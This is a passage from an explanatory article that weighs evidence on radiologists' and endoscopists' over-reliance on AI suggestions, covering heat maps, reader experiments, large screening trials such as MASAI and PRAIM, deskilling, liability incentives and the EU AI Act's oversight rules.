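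The benefit is less certain than it appears from these figures. The session with heat maps apparently came last for everyone, so the radiologists were seeing the mammograms for the third time and had more practice with the AI. The least experienced group had two people, who together were misled in 25 decisions without the maps and 12 with them. In the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, the odds of following an altered grade that appeared first fell by 44% with the maps, compared with 62% when calculated from the raw counts in the table.

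The counts also include some errors that the altered grades didn't cause, since some radiologists would have given the same grades without seeing them. But when radiologists answered before seeing the altered grade, those who were wrong from the start had no correct answer to abandon. If 86% of first answers were right, as unaided readings of the other cases were, the altered grades overturned about 39% of the correct ones, not 33.9%.

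The researchers altered the grades but may have left the heat maps as the model produced them. If so, the map in an altered case still reflected the original output, and a radiologist who saw a suggested 4 with only a faint glow on the map had good reason to suspect the grade. When a real model makes a mistake, the grade and the map come from the same faulty calculation, so the map is likely to highlight the tissue that misled the model and appear to confirm the wrong grade.

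In the experiment with chocolate moulds, by contrast, a box around an intact bar did harm even though the AI had classified the mould correctly. Both results fit the idea that people use a highlight mainly to decide where to look. On this account, whether a highlight helps or hurts depends on whether it marks the right place, regardless of whether the AI's grade is correct. Müller's review, in which saliency maps helped mainly beside correct answers, is also consistent with this idea.

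Larger samples of radiologists have not shown the same benefit from explanations. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists no explanation, a partial one or an extensive one for each suggested grade. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions in all three conditions, and the amount of explanation made little difference. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis, covering many kinds of task, in which explanations did not reliably change how well people performed with an AI. They also cite individual studies in which explanations increased over-reliance.

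Explanations are also of limited use against omission errors, because a heat map will usually be blank where the model detected nothing, just as the space outside a box is. Some of the altered grades were too low, but AuntMinnieEurope does not report results for these separately from those that were too high, so its coverage does not show whether heat maps helped radiologists resist false reassurance.

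### Making people think first

Explanations help less than expected, perhaps partly because people do not examine them. Accepting a suggestion because it comes with an explanation takes less effort than checking whether the explanation makes sense. Cognitive forcing means interrupting this habit by making people reason before they accept an answer.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to reduce over-reliance in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Online volunteers looked at pictures of meals and decided which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often under these conditions than when the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, although they still followed some. They gave the lowest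 ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who generally enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Students who searched mammograms before seeing the marks had mixed results. Their task was a visual search, unlike choosing an ingredient. In Pesapane's study, deciding first barely helped radiologists. Altered grades misled them in 33.9% of cases when the grades appeared afterwards and 36.1% when they appeared at the start. The researchers still suggest that a safer workflow may need an unaided first reading, with a written record of the reader's impression. They also recommend training on common AI failures and on cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed.

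Another approach is to show people the model's evidence without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this in an experiment on checking written facts. It helped people when the model was right and did not hurt them when the model was wrong. With text, a person can read a source and reach their own verdict. Evidence and verdict are harder to separate in an image, because a mark on a patch of tissue already implies that something may be wrong there.

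## Net effects in screening and other real work

In a large Swedish trial and a large German study of breast screening, readers using today's AI found more cancers than readers without it, and the share of women recalled did not increase significantly. But neither study has fully established how readers did on the cancers that the AI missed, so the overall results could include losses like those in the reading experiments. The older CAD did worse in practice, which is a reason to measure the net effect directly.

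### The first generation of CAD

American clinics widely adopted CAD after it was approved in the late 1990s, and insurers paid for it. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the benefit people had assumed.

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 American centres, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. In those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 300 more false alarms for every 10,000 women. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Across all the centres, accuracy measured by AUC was lower with CAD than without it.

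*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found no benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD) on any measure. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, and sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it.

Neither study assigned CAD at random, so the centres that bought it may have differed from the others in ways that affected accuracy. But Lehman and colleagues also looked at radiologists who had read both with and without CAD, and found that they were significantly less sensitive with it. An average effect near zero also fits the British reanalysis in which CAD helped weaker readers with easy cancers and hurt the strongest readers on hard ones.

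### Why laboratory losses do not carry over directly

Test sets in reading experiments contain far more cancers and software errors than screening does. In some experiments, the researchers made up the suggestions instead of using AI. Readers' mistakes don't harm patients, and readers get little practice with the software.

These differences bias the results in different directions. Readers may take less care when no patient depends on them, which would exaggerate the harm. But they also have not had months of mostly correct suggestions to make them complacent, which would understate it.

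The mix of cases alone can greatly change readers' decisions. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists shared the double-reading, first without AI and six weeks later with marks and scores from a commercial AI product. The researchers also had the original screening radiologists' decisions on the same images. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

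| | Original screening | Test set without AI | Test set with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| d′ | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Criterion, c | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Nobody told the three radiologists how many of the women had cancer, but they apparently noticed that many did and became much more willing to recall women. They were also worse than the original readers at telling cancers from healthy breasts, perhaps because they could not see earlier mammograms or the women's histories. If they read this way in real screening, they would recall a third of healthy women.

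With the AI, the readers missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed. Specificity rose by 19 points and d′ also rose, so they were better at telling cancers from healthy breasts, even though sensitivity alone would suggest that the AI had harmed their performance. The software's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancers are rare, and using it moved the readers back towards recalling as sparingly as they would there. Individual readers changed from "recall" to "no recall" 168 times and the other way only six times.

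Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift towards the software's threshold from a general increase in errors caused by trusting wrong output. They suggest that programmes could use the shift, for instance to make radiologists' recall rates more similar. It may also explain part of the loss in the 2026 eye-tracking study, which used the same company's software on a set where two-thirds of the women had cancer. With AI, those readers also recalled fewer women, whether or not the women had cancer. In real screening, readers already recall few women, so the software would have far fewer excess recalls to correct. However, everyone in both studies read without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed.

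The software can also change between laboratory and clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service, first tested the system on 115,973 stored mammograms. When the researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new images differed enough that its threshold needed resetting.

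### Weighing losses against gains at natural rates

The net effect depends on how many cancers a model misses in ordinary screening, and how many of those cancers readers would have found without it. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives figures for estimating both. An AI system scored old mammograms from 949 women whose cancers two radiologists had found at screening, and from 305 women with interval cancers, which are found after a clear result and before the next screening. It gave its top score to 92.7% of the women with screen-detected cancers and 40.0% of those with interval cancers.

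If any lower score counts as a miss, the Norwegian system missed 252 of the 1,254 cancers (20%). The radiologists, reading without AI, had found only 69 of those 252 (27%), which limits how many additional cancers over-reliance could cause them to miss. In the eye-tracking study, by contrast, readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that the software missed.

If readers using this system missed 45% of the 69 cancers, the same share as in the eye-tracking study, they would miss 31. The AI had also given its top score to 122 cancers that the radiologists had missed, so readers would offset the loss by finding about a quarter of those.

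That estimate somewhat favors the AI, because the AI can give a cancer a high score but mark the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a 2026 review of 46 interval cancers on three-dimensional mammograms, found that an AI marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. If only about 60% of the 122 high-scoring cancers had a correct mark, readers would have to find just over 40% of them to break even. Software could still break even at that higher rate while causing a good deal of harm on the cancers it misses.

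### Three studies of AI in use

Much of the current evidence from screening itself comes from three studies. Detection results from the Swedish MASAI trial appear in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and its final results appear in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The German study, PRAIM, appears in Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Hall (2026), *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes an American study from the July 2026 issue of Radiology.

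| | MASAI | PRAIM | American study, general radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 105,934 women, assigned at random | 461,818 women; radiologists chose when to use AI | Before and after a new AI workflow |
| Use of the AI | Sorting cases, then marks | "Normal" tags, then alerts as a second check | AI support while reading, then a second check by a specialist |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without → with AI | 5.0 → 6.4 | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.76 → 4.99 |
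| Recalls, without → with AI | 1.9% → 2.1% | 3.8% → 3.7% | 9.1% → 10.4% |
| Data on cancers missed at screening | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Separate results for cancers the AI missed | Under way | Only for those readers found | None reported |

### MASAI: one reader instead of two

In MASAI, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, as is usual in Europe.

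Readers could see the score from the start, but they could switch on the marks only after they had finished reading the images. The marks therefore couldn't influence their first search, but a low score could still reassure them. The instructions also told readers to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false, which made agreeing with the machine the default in those cases.

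The AI group had 76 more cancers detected and 83 more recalls than the control group, so only seven more false alarms, in groups of about 53,000 women each. Its radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. If low AI scores had made them careless, the cancers they missed should have appeared later as interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group.

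The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, which makes a large net harm unlikely but does not establish a reduction. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because detected and interval cancers together totalled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Chance may also have contributed. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

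The trial also can't show how many cancers were missed because of over-reliance. A mammogram with a low score has only one reader, who knows the score, so a cancer can be missed because the score reassured that reader or because nobody else looked. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team was running the same AI on the control group's mammograms and reviewing the interval cancers. Comparing low-scoring cancers in the two groups would show only the combined effect of seeing the score and having one reader, because the control group's readers did not see the score and every case had two of them.

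### PRAIM: a tag for normal images and an alert for suspicious ones

The German software tagged 57% of the examinations as normal. Its safety net alerted radiologists when they judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed the location, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. As in MASAI, where the marks were delayed, radiologists first searched the images without marks.

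In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. At least one alert in 11 was therefore for a woman with cancer. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the German programme, so the other reader may have flagged some of these cancers anyway. Eisemann and colleagues' claim that they would otherwise have been missed is therefore probably too strong.

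The study also provides rare data on the AI's misses in real work, because the software analysed every examination, including those for which neither radiologist saw its output. Among examinations the software tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 when they used AI and 25 in 107,164 when they did not. If the radiologists using AI had found cancers at the same rate as those working without it, they would have found 36, so as many as 16 cancers may have gone unnoticed because of the tag.

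There are good reasons to doubt that over-reliance caused the whole shortfall. With so few cancers, chance would produce a gap this large in about one study in 15. The figures are also unadjusted, and radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, sometimes after seeing the tag. Radiologists who used it recalled slightly more of the women with a "normal" tag (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8), whereas trusting the tag too much should have led them to recall fewer.

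Even the worst-case loss of 16 cancers is small compared with the 204 found after accepted alerts. But both numbers include only cancers that somebody found. If the AI and both radiologists missed a cancer, it will appear only in the follow-up data, which were not yet available.

The overall gain is less certain than in MASAI because this study was not randomized. Some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers, who include staff of the company that makes the AI, discovered this during the study and changed their statistical method to correct for it. Much of the adjusted gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never spread. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000,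 could be due to chance.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The study did not time reading without AI, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the tag rather than from easier images.

A programme could also leave the tagged images unread. The researchers calculated that this would have kept nearly all of the gain in detection and lowered recalls by 15% compared with reading without AI. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a similar approach in a Spanish study of 31,301 women, where radiologists left about two-thirds of the examinations unread. Radiologists cannot over-rely on the AI for images they don't read, but any cancer that it scores as low risk goes unfound until a later test or a symptom reveals it.

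### The American study: AI with a specialist behind it

Most American mammograms have a single reader, often a general radiologist. The 60 general radiologists in the July 2026 study found a third more cancers with the AI workflow, and their detection rate came close to that of breast specialists using the same workflow. The 35 specialists did not improve significantly. For every 10,000 women screened, general radiologists using the workflow found about 12 more cancers and raised about 122 more false alarms.

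Part of the gain may come from a second human opinion, because a breast-imaging expert reviewed any examination that the AI marked as suspicious but the radiologist cleared. The researchers also acknowledge that knowing about this review may have changed how often the radiologists recalled women, much as the promise of a second look made volunteers in an earlier experiment search less of each image.

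The comparison was with older CAD, not unaided reading. The vendor's own account, *Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, apparently describes the same data, since it has the same numbers of radiologists in each group. It compares examinations from September 2021 to May 2022, when the radiologists used the older CAD, with examinations from August to December 2022. Anything else that changed between those periods could have affected the result. The lead researcher works for the vendor.

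Hall reports that the researchers had no data on interval cancers or false negatives, so the study cannot show whether radiologists became worse at finding cancers that the AI missed. This matters because the expert reviewed only examinations that the AI had flagged and could not catch those cancers.

### What happens to skill without the machine

A doctor who gets used to a machine's marks may search less well without them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for polyps on live video from inside the bowel. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer.

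AI raises the adenoma detection rate while it is in use. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it among 685 patients, and 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it among 1,058. The extra adenomas found in the first trial were mainly small, and neither trial measured how many patients later developed cancer.

A 2025 study from Poland compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. Across 1,443 patients, the detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. Both figures are for examinations without AI, although Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, describes the 28.4% as the rate with it.

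The study's design leaves open other explanations for the fall. The patients seen before and after were different, and the second group may have had fewer adenomas. Workloads or working habits may also have changed, and the study had no group of doctors who never used AI for comparison. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal from a single before-and-after study. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that they had not expected the fall and had collected no data on its cause. He suspects that doctors had grown used to waiting for the green box that the software draws around a polyp, and compares them to drivers who depend on satellite navigation.

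If he is right, the doctors' habit of searching may have weakened more than their ability to recognise polyps, and practice without the AI might restore that habit. The study did not test this.

If the finding holds, it also makes over-reliance harder to measure, because doctors' unaided performance can fall. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 70% of the polyps that the software misses, but finds only 40% of them with the software running, a loss of 30 points. If years of use lower the unaided figure to 50%, the measured loss shrinks to 10 points, although patients are no better off. A fair comparison would need a baseline from before the doctor started using the software, or from similar doctors who never used it.

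### How liability can reward agreement

A radiologist who overrules the software also has to consider how a court might judge that decision. In a 2026 mock-jury experiment, nearly 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who had looked at a scan once and disagreed with a correct AI flag. The share was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

Cases over dismissed AI flags reach court only when the AI was right, because correctly dismissing a false flag harms no patient. A radiologist gets no credit for a hundred correct dismissals, but if she wrongly dismisses one flag, there is a record that she dismissed a correct warning.

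A simple calculation shows how this can change decisions. Let M be the cost of missing a cancer and R the cost of recalling a healthy woman. Recalling is the better choice when the probability of cancer is higher than

R / (M + R)

If missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the radiologist should recall any woman whose probability of cancer is above 2%. Now suppose that missing a cancer the AI had flagged is twice as bad for the radiologist, because of the risk of a lawsuit. Her threshold for flagged images falls to about 1%, and she recalls women she would otherwise have sent home, even if she doesn't trust the AI. This matches the brain-aneurysm study, in which some radiologists said they felt obliged to follow up marks they doubted.

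When the AI has found nothing, the same incentive may work in the opposite direction, because a radiologist who agrees with it and misses a cancer can at least say that the software missed it too. The mock-jury figures do not cover that case.

The findings suggest that a separate first reading offers some legal protection, even though about half of the participants still blamed the radiologist who had read twice. Pesapane recommends writing a brief note whenever reader and machine disagree. Such notes would show where the software fails in a particular department, but they would also give a plaintiff's lawyer a written record of every flag the radiologist rejected.

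### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including much medical imaging software, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article names as automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output.

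The article neither limits how much accuracy readers may lose when the system is wrong nor explicitly requires anyone to measure that loss. Awareness alone may achieve little, since in the experiments with simulated mammograms even a blunt warning did not help people find the cancers not marked with a box.

These duties have not yet taken effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 14 should therefore apply to mammography software from 2 August 2028.
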